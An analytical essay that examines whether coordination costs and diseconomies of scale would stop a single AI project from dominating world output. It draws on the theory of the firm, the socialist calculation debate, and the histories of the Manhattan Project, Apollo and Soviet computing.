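# Coordination costs and diseconomies of scale as limits on a dominant AI project

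## The argument and the measures it needs

An organization has diseconomies of scale when its cost per unit of output rises as it grows. Since at least the 1930s, economists have used this idea to explain why firms stay small relative to the economies they trade in. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used it to argue that the cost of running something so large would stop any single AI developer, government programme or AI system before it came to control most of the world's output.

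Much of the worry about advanced AI is a worry about concentration. A project with a modest lead might turn that lead into more research, more money and more machines until it outweighed everyone else combined. A cost that grows with size would be a natural brake on this. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Organizations gain from size, because a larger one spreads its fixed costs over more output and can divide work more finely.
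2. Organizations also pay for size, because more people and more units take more effort to direct, inform and check.
3. Beyond some size, further growth costs more than it gains.
4. For that reason no firm or state has taken most of world output.
5. An AI project is an organization.
6. An AI project will therefore stop short of most of world output too.

Few people would dispute steps 1 and 2. The trouble starts after them, and seeing where requires some definitions and a few numbers.

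### What size saves and what it costs

An organization has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as it grows, and diseconomies of scale when that cost rises. Training gives AI developers clear economies of scale. A model costs the same to train whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, so each extra user lowers the training cost per user.

A simple formula puts both effects together. Let an organization produce $q$ units at an average cost of

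$$AC(q) = \frac{F}{q} + c + kq$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost, $c$ is a cost per unit that does not depend on size, and $k$ sets how fast the burden of coordination grows. At small sizes the average falls, since $F/q$ shrinks quickly. At large sizes it rises, since $kq$ keeps growing. The cheapest size is $q^* = \sqrt{F/k}$. This is a sketch and real cost curves may look quite different, but it does separate two claims that people tend to run together. Step 3 amounts to saying that $k$ is greater than zero. The conclusion in step 6 also requires $q^*$ to lie far below world output, which is a much stronger claim.

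Coordination cost is whatever an organization spends or loses in making its parts act together. It includes managers' salaries, meetings and audits, as well as losses from duplicated work and late decisions. One part of it, agency cost, arises because members' goals differ from those of the organization's owner, as when an employee shirks or a division head pads a budget. The other part, communication cost, would remain even if all members shared the same goals, because information takes time and effort to send, absorb and use. For example, a perfectly loyal branch manager still has to explain the local market to executives at headquarters, who have to find time to listen.

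*Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997) surveys the economic literature and draws from the economist Oliver Williamson four sources of trouble in large firms. Reports lose accuracy as they pass up through layers of managers, which is a communication cost. Senior managers who answer to nobody in particular serve themselves, and large firms pay for tenure and rank more than for merit; both of these are agency costs. The fourth source is alienation, in which workers in a very large firm cannot see what their task is for and so care less about it. Alienation does not fit neatly into either category and seems to involve both kinds of cost.

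The distinction between agency cost and communication cost matters more for AI than for human firms. A developer can run many copies of one trained model at once, and those copies might all share one set of goals. If they did, there would be no agency cost among them, but shared goals alone would not eliminate communication cost.

### A training system, an organization and an owner

A dominant AI project is a single firm, state programme or AI system that controls most of the world's output or most of its AI capability. A laboratory could meet the second condition without the first if it held most of the world's AI capability for a time but sold little.

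People who argue that AI projects cannot grow without bound often have different limits in mind. One is a limit on the size of a single training system, since past some number of chips the machines may spend so long exchanging results that adding more achieves little. Another is a limit on the size of a single organization, which is the subject of the theory of the firm. A third is a limit on the share of the world that a single owner can hold. A low limit on one of these does not imply a low limit on the next, because an organization can run several training systems and an owner can hold several organizations.

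Project Rainier is a current example that involves all three. Amazon (2026), in its results for 2025, described it as a cluster of more than 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, on which the AI developer Anthropic trains its model Claude. An engineering limit on clusters would constrain Project Rainier but would not stop Anthropic from renting a second cluster for another model. Management problems at Anthropic would not stop Amazon from selling computing to Anthropic's competitors, and Amazon announced an agreement with one of them, OpenAI, in the same results.

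Separating an organization from its owner is an old problem in measuring firms. A holding company that owns fifty firms and directs none of them counts as one firm by ownership but fifty by organization. Canbäck lists four places to draw a firm's boundary: where prices replace internal planning, where ownership ends, where a network of partners ends, or where influence ends. The choice can change a firm's measured size about tenfold. In the 1990s Toyota employed around 110,000 people directly but, on Canbäck's figures, had about a million within its sphere of influence, including suppliers and allies.

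An owner can keep coordination costs low by leaving the parts alone and collecting the profits. Whether that would amount to dominance depends on whether the owner could still direct the parts when it mattered.

### How much of the world one firm or state has held

Amazon is the largest firm in the world by revenue. It topped Fortune's Global 500 list (Fortune, 2026), ending Walmart's twelve years in first place. Amazon reported net sales of $716.9 billion for 2025, compared with $713.2 billion for Walmart in the twelve months to the end of January 2026, according to *Amazon Dethrones Walmart as World's Biggest Company by Sales* in the trade outlet TTNews.

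For the world total, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), estimated output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{716.9}{118{,}176} \approx 0.61\%$$

Even that small share is too high, because revenue includes the cost of the things a producer buys in, while world output counts only the value each producer adds to them. Suppose a farmer sells grain to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread for $3. Their revenues total $6, but the economy has produced $3 worth of bread. The baker's revenue equals all of that output, although the baker added only a third of it.

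People still often compare firms' revenue with economic output. Fortune notes that the revenue of its 500 firms, $43.1 trillion, is more than a third of world GDP. The arithmetic is correct, but readers can easily mistake the figure for the firms' share of world output. Canbäck calls revenue "fairly useless" as a measure of size. When he wrote, four of the top five firms by revenue were Japanese trading houses, which mostly passed on goods that others had made.

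Amazon does not publish its value added, so outsiders have to estimate it. Subtracting the cost of sales ($356.4 billion) from net sales leaves $360.5 billion, or 0.31% of world output. This estimate could be too high, because some of Amazon's other expenses also pay outside suppliers, or too low, because the cost of sales may include wages. Adding operating income ($80.0 billion) to stock-based pay ($19.5 billion) gives a lower bound of 0.08% of world output, which excludes all cash wages. The true share is probably between a tenth and a third of one percent. Revisions to the world total hardly affect these percentages. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025), published six months earlier, put world output for the same year at $117.2 trillion, which gives the same rounded figures.

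States are far larger, though how much larger depends on the exchange rate used. Market rates give the dollar value of a country's output. Purchasing power parity adjusts for price differences between countries, which raises poorer countries' share of world output. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives the shares for 2025 at purchasing power parity. The market-rate percentages below are calculated from IMF projections for 2026, as reported by the Romanian newspaper Bursa in *Advanced and large emerging economies to dominate world economy rankings in 2026* (2026).

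| Firm or state | Year | Basis | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | Revenue, market rates | 0.61% |
| Amazon | 2025 | Sales less cost of sales, market rates | 0.31% |
| United States | 2025 | Purchasing power parity | 14.6% |
| United States | 2026, projected | Market rates | 26% |
| China | 2025 | Purchasing power parity | 19.6% |
| China | 2026, projected | Market rates | 17% |
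| British Empire | About 1870 | Historical reconstruction | Roughly a fifth to a quarter |
| Qing China | About 1820 | Historical reconstruction | Roughly a third |

The two historical rows follow the reconstructions of the economic historian Angus Maddison and are much less reliable than the rest. No government kept national accounts in 1820, so historians estimate a population and an income per head, multiply the two, and convert the result into modern international prices. If Chinese output was a fifth lower than an estimate of one third implies, and the figure for everyone else was right, the Chinese share falls to about 29%. If it was a fifth higher, the share rises to about 38%. The British Empire's share also depends on which territories are counted, since India alone made up roughly half of the empire's output. Even allowing for large errors, neither empire produced most of the world's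 output.

Comparing states with firms raises another problem. The shares in the table count everything people produced within a state's borders, and no government directed all of it. Millions of separate firms and households produce American output. The Qing court taxed and administered its territory, but it did not run the farms. These percentages therefore overstate what one organization has managed to control, perhaps by a lot.

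### Why the shares do not settle the cause

The largest firm would have to grow more than a hundredfold to reach half of today's world output, and the largest states of the past two centuries stayed below half. Taken at face value, these figures support the claim in step 4 that no firm or state dominates. But step 4 also gives a reason for this, and shares of output cannot show whether that reason is correct.

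Canbäck argues that size must have disadvantages, because otherwise industries would have gone on concentrating until one firm was left. This argument shows only that something stops firms from growing. Canbäck attributes the limit to bureaucracy, but other things also stop firms from growing, and he concedes that nobody had coherently quantified the disadvantages of size.

Factors other than coordination costs also limit the size of firms and states. One is law. The United States Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and the complaint was not about the company's internal efficiency. Rivals also limit a firm's growth, and Amazon has a fairly large one in Walmart. Demand sets another limit, since a firm that sold all of the world's salt would still have a tiny share of world output and would have to succeed in one unrelated industry after another to get further. New industries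 also keep appearing, which Canbäck gives as the main reason that overall concentration in American industry did not rise between 1899 and 1939 even as older industries consolidated. States are also limited by war. The coalition of powers that defeated Napoleonic France in 1814 would have threatened a well-administered empire as well as a badly administered one.

It is also unclear whether today's largest firm, Amazon, has reached any limit on its size. Its sales grew 12% in 2025, while the IMF's figure for world output in dollars grew about 6%. Its operating expenses fell from 89.2 to 88.8 cents per dollar of sales. A firm limited by diseconomies of scale ought to have worse figures than these, though one year of one company proves little, particularly as Amazon's cloud business, which earns much higher margins than its shops, grew faster than the rest.

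The cause matters because each candidate would restrain an AI project under different conditions. Antitrust law would restrain it for as long as courts could enforce their orders against it. Rivals would restrain it unless its lead became too large. Limited demand in any one industry would do little to restrain a project whose systems could work in all of them. Of these candidates, only coordination cost would slow a project with no rivals, no regulator and unlimited customers, and step 6 relies on it alone.

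Even if coordination costs do limit the growth of firms, step 5 requires that they also limit AI projects. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, doubt this because the obstacles that keep human firms from growing without bound seem to them intrinsic to humans. People can only talk so fast and most of them dislike work, whereas artificial agents can pass information almost instantly and designers can in principle build them not to shirk. However, Hadfield and Koh also note that developers cannot be sure what goals their training has produced, so an AI workforce could have agency costs of its own.

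The size of the change matters as well as its direction, and the size needed depends mostly on the shape of the cost curve. Suppose Amazon, at about 0.3% of world output, is exactly at its cheapest size. In the formula given earlier, that size grows with the square root of $F/k$, so $F/k$ would have to rise about 27,000-fold to move it to half of world output. If coordination cost per unit instead grows only with the logarithm of size, the cheapest size is $F/k$ itself, and a rise of about 160-fold is enough. Logarithmic growth is plausible if the cost depends on the number of management layers and each new layer multiplies the headcount. AI could plausibly change both terms, raising fixed costs through expensive training and lowering $k$ through cheaper coordination. The table of shares doesn't show which curve is closer to the truth.

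Finally, a firm's internal costs matter only relative to the cost of using the market. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm stops growing when organizing one more transaction internally costs more than carrying it out through the market. Cheaper coordination inside the firm therefore lets it grow larger. But Hadfield and Koh also expect AI agents to make markets cheaper to use, by searching for products and checking prices for their users, which would favor smaller firms. Whether AI makes firms larger or smaller depends on which cost falls further.

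## Why one firm or one planner does not run everything (1920–1945)

In a new 1933 preface to his book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight posed a puzzle. A firm that absorbs its competitors can raise its prices, so every firm has a reason to keep growing toward monopoly. Knight reasoned that competition could survive only if an equally powerful force made firms less efficient as they grew. He could not say what that force was. *Proposal for a Test of the Transaction Cost Explanation of Diseconomies* (Canback) quotes his complaint from 1921 that economists often mentioned "diminishing returns to management" but hardly ever studied it. By 1933 he thought the link between a firm's size and its efficiency was largely a matter of historical accident. Coase took this as a challenge in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), and by then two other economists working in Britain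 had proposed their own answers.

### The factor a firm cannot buy more of

Cristiano (2015), in *Theories of the Firm in England Before Coase*, counts Austin Robinson of Cambridge among the economists who rejected the belief, common in Britain at the time, that bigger firms were always more efficient. In his 1931 book on competitive industry, Robinson named five factors that determine the best size for a firm. The blog post *The division of labour and the firm* (2016) lists them as technique, management, finance, marketing and the risk of fluctuations. The best size can differ from one factor to another. For example, a steelworks might need 5,000 workers to keep its furnaces busy while its managers can cope with only 1,000, so the owner has to settle for something in between. In *The Problem of Management and the Size of the Firm* (1934), Robinson focused on management and argued that coordination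 costs rise as a firm grows until they outweigh the technical gains.

In *The Equilibrium of the Firm* (1934), Nicholas Kaldor asked why a firm's cost per unit should rise as it grows. A firm that can double everything it uses should be able to double its output at the same cost per unit, so if the cost rises, something must stay fixed while the rest grows. Kaldor considered three jobs that economists grouped together as "enterprise". A firm can expand risk-bearing by finding more shareholders. It can expand supervision by hiring more supervisors, and a hundred of them may watch a hundred workshops as well as one watches one. That left coordination, which is deciding what the firm should do and making the decisions fit together. A firm cannot expand this by hiring a second coordinator, because whoever makes a decision must weigh it against all the firm's other decisions, which requires one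 mind or a board small enough to act like one.

Kaldor then noticed that his own answer set no limit to a firm's size in a world where tastes, techniques and prices never changed. Coordination is needed only while there are adjustments to make. In that unchanging world, managers would eventually finish adjusting, supervisors would keep the routine going, and the fixed factor would no longer be needed. Knight had made a similar point about a world of perfect knowledge, where managers, if there were any, would only carry out routine.

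If Kaldor was right, the limit on a firm's size should be tightest when markets and technology are changing quickly, which is also when people expect an AI project to pull ahead. But the limit he described comes from one human mind's capacity to consider a firm's decisions together. A single AI system that could compare many more decisions at once would add to that capacity. Running more copies of a model would not obviously do so, because each copy would have to learn what the others had decided.

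### Coase's margin

Coase started with a more basic question, which was why firms exist. Economists usually said that prices coordinate production. When a material becomes more valuable in one use than another, its owners sell it to the higher bidder. Coase pointed out that this isn't how things work inside a firm, where a worker usually moves from one department to another because a manager has told him to.

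His explanation was that using the market costs something. Buyers have to find out prices, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many of these with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions, within limits, for a wage. This is especially useful when the employer can't yet say what will need doing.

Coase gave three possible reasons why one big firm doesn't carry on all production, even though organizing can save money. The cost of organizing each extra transaction may rise as the firm grows. Managers may make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. A large firm may have to pay more for what it uses, for instance because capable people would rather run their own small businesses. He expected organizing costs and mistakes to increase as a firm's activities spread over more places, became less alike and faced more frequent price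 changes.

A firm therefore stops growing once the next transaction would be cheaper on the market or in another firm. Suppose that each market transaction costs \$10 in searching and bargaining, and that organizing the $n$-th transaction inside the firm costs $2 + 0.04n$ dollars. The hundredth costs \$6, so the firm keeps it inside. Growth stops where

$$2 + 0.04n = 10, \qquad n = 200$$

More generally, if a market transaction costs $m$ and the $n$-th internal one costs $a + bn$, the firm stops at $n^* = (m-a)/b$.

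A rival firm can stop the growth earlier. Suppose there are 300 transactions to organize and two such firms have 150 each. Each firm's last transaction costs \$8, which is less than the market's \$10. If one firm took over the other, its 300th transaction would cost \$14, and organizing the other firm's 150 transactions would cost it \$900 more than it cost the other firm. The takeover pays only if the two firms were spending more than \$900 on dealing with each other. This assumes that one coordinator runs the whole merged firm and that the owner does not leave the second firm's manager in charge of its work.

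Coase also saw that markets could survive even if there were only one firm, because some transactions might always be cheaper on the market while that firm organized all the rest. An eventual rise in the cost of making one product does not by itself explain why there are several firms either, because a firm can move into a second product once that becomes cheaper to organize than more of the first. The standard cost curves of his day left out this possibility because they described a firm with one product. An explanation of why there is more than one firm has to show that organizing costs, mistakes or the prices a firm pays rise with its total size.

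New technology complicates the picture. Coase first wrote that the telephone and the telegraph tend to make firms larger, because they make it cheaper to direct people at a distance. In a footnote he added that most inventions change the cost of using the market as well, and that a telephone which helped buyers and sellers more than it helped managers would make firms smaller. The example above shows how far the result can swing:

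| Change | Cost of a market transaction | Cost of the $n$-th internal transaction | Transactions inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$10 | $2 + 0.04n$ | 200 |
| Both costs halve | \$5 | $1 + 0.02n$ | 200 |
| Internal cost halves, market cost falls 30% | \$7 | $1 + 0.02n$ | 300 |
| Internal cost halves, market cost falls 80% | \$2 | $1 + 0.02n$ | 50 |

In the last three rows, managers become equally good at organizing, and the firm stays the same size, grows by half, or shrinks to a quarter of its size.

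In every row of the table, the internal cost still rises with each transaction. If $b$ fell to zero while $a$ stayed below $m$, there would be no size at which the firm should stop growing. For an AI project, then, whether the cost of coordination keeps rising with size matters more than whether that cost is low. We can't answer this from Coase's article, because he offered no measurements. He also admitted that he could not say whether managers' diminishing returns or the rising price of staff and materials was likely to matter more.

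### Planning without prices

Coase observed that a government planning an industry and a businessman organizing his departments both do something that prices could have done. The main difference he saw was that firms arise voluntarily, because they are more efficient than the alternative, while a state imposes its plan. By then, economists had been arguing for years about whether a state could plan a whole economy, a dispute now known as the socialist calculation debate.

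The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate over socialist planning in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He accepted that citizens of a socialist state might still trade consumer goods, so bread and shoes could have prices. But if the state owned every mine, machine and railway, nobody would buy or sell them, and they would have no prices. A planner choosing between two railway routes, one needing more steel and the other more digging, could learn from engineers how much of everything each route would use. Without prices, she would still have no common unit for adding up the steel, machines and labor, so she could not tell which route would cost society less.

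Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices of capital goods without a market. The board would announce a price for each good and order managers to treat it as fixed. The managers would choose the cheapest method of production and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then watch for shortages and surpluses and adjust its prices. If factories ordered 120 tons of steel at \$50 a ton and the mills offered only 90, the board would try \$60. If orders then fell to 100 tons and the mills offered 110, the board would try a price between the two. Lange claimed that markets find their prices by much the same trial and error.

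*Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics* (Lerner, 1937) examined what instructions planners should give managers. The simplest is to maximize the profits of their own enterprise, which means expanding until the extra revenue from one more unit equals its extra cost. Lerner showed that this produces the result the planners want only under perfect competition, where no enterprise is large enough to affect the price. The manager of a country's only steelworks could raise his profits by making less steel. In theory, planners can prevent this by telling him to expand until his extra cost equals the price, but they then have to check cost figures that he knows much better than they do.

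### Hayek's person on the spot

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought that Lange and Lerner had solved the wrong problem. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one mind held all the relevant facts, but no mind ever does. He accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but thought that an economy also relies heavily on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, someone who knows of a machine that stands idle half the day, and an estate agent whose only knowledge is of short-lived opportunities.

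A central board cannot easily collect such facts. It works from statistics, and statisticians have to group items that differ in location and quality, even though those differences may matter for a decision. Hayek, like Kaldor, saw change as central to the problem. Planning would be far easier if planners could settle a detailed plan for years ahead and keep to it, but suppliers fail to deliver and someone else has to step in the same day. Hayek noted that even a large mechanized factory depends on being able to buy roof tiles and stationery from outside at short notice.

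Hayek concluded that the people who know the local facts should make the decisions, but they also need to know how their choices fit in with everyone else's. He thought that prices gave them this information in a very compressed form. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users economize. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and hardly anyone involved needs to know why tin became scarcer. Hayek granted that one mind with all the information could conceivably arrive at the same result. But he argued that it would still have to give each scarce resource a number for its value and work from those numbers, since it could not rethink the entire plan after every small change. On this view, any central planner, human or artificial, would end up using something like prices internally.

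Market prices convey local knowledge only if purchases reflect what buyers want. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI shopping agents could weaken this link. Independent mistakes by many small buyers would roughly cancel out, but a bias shared by many agents would push prices away from what people want. AI might therefore make markets worse at using local knowledge, as well as making planners better at it.

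### What a faster computer would change

The case against central control contains at least three objections, though later writers often treat it as a single "knowledge problem". More computing power would affect them very differently. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns Hayek's argument into a formal model and distinguishes knowledge that its holder cannot transfer from information that could reach the center but would overwhelm any human brain there. Mises's objection, that a central planner would lack market prices, is a third.

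Faster computers help most with the volume of information. If a planner describes an economy of $N$ goods with $N$ linear equations, the standard method of solving them takes about $\tfrac{2}{3}N^3$ arithmetic steps, or roughly $7 \times 10^{17}$ for a million goods. A clerk who did one step every ten seconds would need about 200 billion years. In a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, Lange claimed that an electronic computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. For a million goods that was far too optimistic at the time, but the fastest supercomputers now perform more than $10^{18}$ steps a second, so on paper his claim now holds. However, the work still grows with the cube of the number of goods. A hundred million goods would take the same machine about eight days, during which some of the data would go out of date, although planners could save much of the work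 by using the fact that most goods are ingredients of only a few others.

None of this helps with facts that never reach the computer, however fast its processor is. The shipper may not have written down what he knows, may be unable to put it into words, or may notice it only because he is looking for a profit. Cheaper sensors, better records and software that can make sense of messy documents would move some of this knowledge to the center, but how much would stay behind is an open question. Hayek's argument also doesn't assume that the person on the spot is lazy or disloyal, so loyal AI copies could face the same communication problem.

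The objection about missing prices falls somewhere between the two. Given a full list of resources, techniques and goals, a computer can calculate what an extra ton of steel would be worth to the plan, and it can run Lange's rounds of trial and error much faster than a board of officials. But the list has to come from people who know what their plants could produce and what their customers would give up, so the problem of local knowledge remains. Ordinary firms avoid most of this because they can judge their own departments against outside prices for steel, office space or computing. A project would gradually lose those prices if it came to control most of the world's output, because it would absorb the firms that set them, but it would keep nearly all of them if it controlled most of the world's AI capability and little else.

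## Manhattan, Apollo and Soviet computing as tests of concentrated projects (1942–1991)

A government can concentrate resources on one goal without planning the rest of the economy, and like an ordinary firm, it can still use outside prices to guide its decisions. The best-known examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon. People who expect one AI project to pull far ahead of the rest often cite them. Soviet computing is evidence against this view. The Soviet state had much more power over its economy than the American government did, but it failed to match American computers or to link its factories in a national network.

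*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, compares the two American projects. The American costs and shares of output below come from that report. The American workforce figures come from the official Army and NASA histories, and the Soviet figures are rough.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo program | Soviet civilian computing |
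|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1959–1991 |
| Cost | \$2.2 billion (\$22 billion in 2008 dollars) | \$19.4 billion (\$98 billion in 2008 dollars) | No reliable total; the planned network alone had a price of 20 billion rubles |
| Peak workforce | About 129,000 (1944) | About 410,000 at NASA and its contractors (1965), not all on Apollo | Reportedly about 300,000 on copies of IBM machines, across several countries |
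| Peak share of national output | 0.4% | 0.4% | About 0.5% a year for the network, if the state had built it |
| Organization | One general, a few large contractors | One agency, thousands of contractors | Rival ministries |
| Result | Working bombs in three years | Six landings | No national network; a family of copied computers |
| Lead | Four years | Unmatched on the Moon, two years or less in orbit | None; the copies came about seven years late |

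The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both small next to the US economy. The United States produced perhaps a quarter to a third of world output in those decades, so each project at its peak used a little over 0.1% of world output, which is close to the low estimate for Amazon today. The two projects can therefore show how well a state runs a very large project, but not what happens to an organization that approaches half of world output.

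### The Manhattan Project

The Army put one officer, Leslie Groves, in charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Groves answered to a small committee in Washington, and large companies built and ran his plants at Hanford in Washington State and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Congress hardly supervised him. Stine cites Groves's account that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and that in February 1944 their leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank check for a project they knew nothing about. The project was originally estimated to cost about \$148 million through 1944, but it cost about fifteen times that through 1946.

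Much of the money went to duplication. A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium, or uranium rich in the rare isotope uranium-235. In 1942 nobody knew which a factory could make in time, so Groves paid for both, and for more than one way of enriching uranium. By the end of 1945 the project had spent about \$512 million on a plant that pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, \$478 million on a plant that separated the isotopes with magnets, and \$390 million on the plutonium works. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, cost only \$74 million.

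The duplication helped in ways that Groves had not planned. No single enrichment plant could do the whole job in time, so in 1945 engineers ran them in series, with a cheaper plant handling the first stage. In 1944, scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in their simplest design, a gun that fires one piece of metal into another. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized it within weeks around a harder design that squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives. A manager who wanted the lowest cost per bomb would have picked one route at the start, possibly the wrong one.

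Groves also had a rule that people should know only what they needed for their own jobs, so that no single spy could learn much. This deliberately made communication within the project harder, and the physicist Richard Feynman described one result in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. Officers at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much enriched uranium makes a bomb, but nobody had told them that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. Their workers, who knew even less, were storing it in dangerous quantities. The danger passed only after Los Alamos sent physicists to explain to the staff how neutrons behave. Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer resisted the rule and held a regular colloquium where scientists could hear about one another's problems.

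The need-to-know rule kept loyal workers ignorant but did not keep the design secret. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, separately passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The rule could not keep those details from Fuchs because he needed them for his job in the theoretical division. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project that showed which general methods had worked.

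The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. In July 1949, American intelligence had estimated that mid-1953 was the most likely date. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that spying saved the Soviet program one or two years. If so, perfect secrecy would have extended the American lead to only five or six years, because the Soviets had to find uranium and build reactors even with the information from their spies.

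From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, but they gave it less control than one might expect. It had only nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. Many of the scientists had gone back to their universities, and the Truman administration did not go to war to stop the Soviet program. Having the bomb also did not speed up work on the next one. If a lead in AI does speed up further research, four years of it might be worth much more than a four-year lead in bombs, but the Manhattan Project provides no evidence either way.

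### Apollo

NASA contracted out most of the work on Apollo. Contractors received between 80 and 90 percent of the agency's budget, and in 1965 they employed about 377,000 people on NASA work, compared with about 34,000 on NASA's own payroll. NASA kept enough engineers to check the contractors' work and brought in managers from the missile programs. One of them, the Air Force general Samuel Phillips, made the centers and contractors submit design changes for approval. Otherwise, one team could have made the lunar lander heavier without the team building the rocket knowing about it.

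Information still got lost on its way up NASA's hierarchy. For more than a year NASA's centers disagreed about how to reach the Moon. John Houbolt, an engineer at the Langley center, wanted to leave the main ship in lunar orbit and send down a small lander, which would save a lot of weight. In November 1961 he bypassed his superiors and wrote to NASA's associate administrator to get a proper hearing, and NASA chose his plan the following July. A worse failure began in December 1965, when Phillips sent North American Aviation, which was building the command module, a harsh review of its delays and overspending. James Webb, the head of NASA, apparently learned of the review only when a senator brought it up after a fire in the module had killed three astronauts in January 1967.

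Apollo had high coordination costs but still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. Such costs make a project slower and more dangerous, but they don't stop it as long as its customer keeps paying.

The government's enthusiasm for Apollo was already fading by then. Stine puts the peak of the program's funding at \$3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, three years before the first landing. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, the last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and no American flew into space between July 1975 and April 1981. The United States had set out to reach the Moon first, and once it had, Congress had much less reason to pay, so it would be hard to blame the decline on coordination costs.

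No other country has landed people on the Moon, so in one sense the American lead from Apollo has lasted for more than fifty years, but it did not give the United States control of space. The Soviet Union launched the first space station in 1971. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had already ruled out national claims to the Moon, and landing there neither produced revenue to pay for the next step nor gave the United States a way to keep other countries out.

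The Soviet effort to land on the Moon was less concentrated than Apollo, even though the Soviet economy was more centralized than the American one. *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Asif Siddiqi's history for NASA, describes a program that won approval for a landing only in August 1964 and then split its resources among rival design bureaus. Two leading designers fell out over which fuels to use, and all four test launches of the giant N1 rocket failed.

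### Soviet computing

Similar rivalries ran through Soviet computing. In 1959 the army engineer Anatoly Kitov proposed that civilian planners share the military's computers, and his superiors removed him from his post. Viktor Glushkov, the director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962. His plan, later named OGAS, would have connected as many as 20,000 local terminals through about 200 regional computing centers to one center in Moscow. Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion rubles over fifteen years and expected the savings to repay it several times over. Spread evenly, that is

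$$\frac{20 \text{ billion}}{15} \approx 1.3 \text{ billion rubles a year}$$

or a little under 0.5% of Soviet national income in 1970. The official measure left out most services, so the share of output as Western economists count it would have been lower.

Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), describes how the ministries blocked the plan. The Central Statistical Administration and the Ministry of Finance each stood to lose if the other ran the network. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, considered OGAS in October 1970, neither party leader Leonid Brezhnev nor the prime minister attended. By Glushkov's later account, the finance minister praised simpler uses of computers, such as controlling lights and music in henhouses to increase egg laying. The Politburo agreed to fund separate systems in factories and ministries, but not the network to connect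 them. Many of these systems could not exchange data.

These look mostly like agency costs. The ministries understood OGAS and opposed it because it threatened their own positions. Factory managers disliked it for a different reason. A manager who admitted to spare stocks or idle machines could expect a higher target the next year, so many managers hid them. A network would have sent their false figures to Moscow faster, but it would not have corrected them.

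Meanwhile, in the late 1960s, the Soviet government decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of compatible American computers announced in 1964. There was a good case for copying it, because Soviet institutes had designed many computers that could not run one another's programs, and the System/360 promised a single standard and a large stock of existing software. Sergei Lebedev, the country's leading computer designer, opposed the decision and would have preferred to work with a British company. The first copies arrived around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

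Bureaucracy explains the defeat of OGAS better than it explains the poor state of Soviet computers. Western estimates put the country's stock at only several thousand machines in 1970, so Soviet industry could not have equipped 20,000 sites soon even if the Politburo had approved the plan. Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives. Export controls by the United States and its allies kept out much of the foreign equipment that might have made up the shortage, although some arrived through smuggling and licensed sales. Few managers pressed for computers, since they had little to gain from running their factories more efficiently.

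Many computer makers outside the Soviet bloc also fell behind IBM, which spent about \$5 billion on the System/360, more than double the cost of the Manhattan Project before adjusting for inflation. General Electric and RCA, two large American electronics companies that did not answer to a planning ministry, gave up making mainframe computers in 1970 and 1971.

The Soviet state could run a concentrated project very well when its leaders wanted to. Its atomic bomb program ended the American nuclear monopoly, even though it worked under the same kind of planning as OGAS and in a country that war had just ruined. Stalin wanted the bomb, and he let his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, take people and materials from wherever he liked, including the prison camps. The bomb didn't threaten any ministry's role, whereas OGAS needed help from ministries whose work it would partly replace, and it had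 no patron strong enough to overrule them.

### How far three cases can carry the argument

Stine also examines federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil shock. It cost \$118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, nearly as much as Manhattan and Apollo together, and most people regard it as the least successful of the three. She points to two differences. Manhattan and Apollo each had a single concrete goal, while the energy program was meant to deliver a variety of energy sources, commercial success and a cleaner environment. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas new energy technology had to attract private buyers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government company that backed large fuel projects, closed in 1986 partly because oil had become cheap again.

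Both differences seem important, but funding differed too. At its peak, energy research took only 0.1% of national output, a quarter of the share that Manhattan or Apollo took. It may have achieved less because its goals conflicted, because its buyers lost interest, or because its annual funding was never large enough, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

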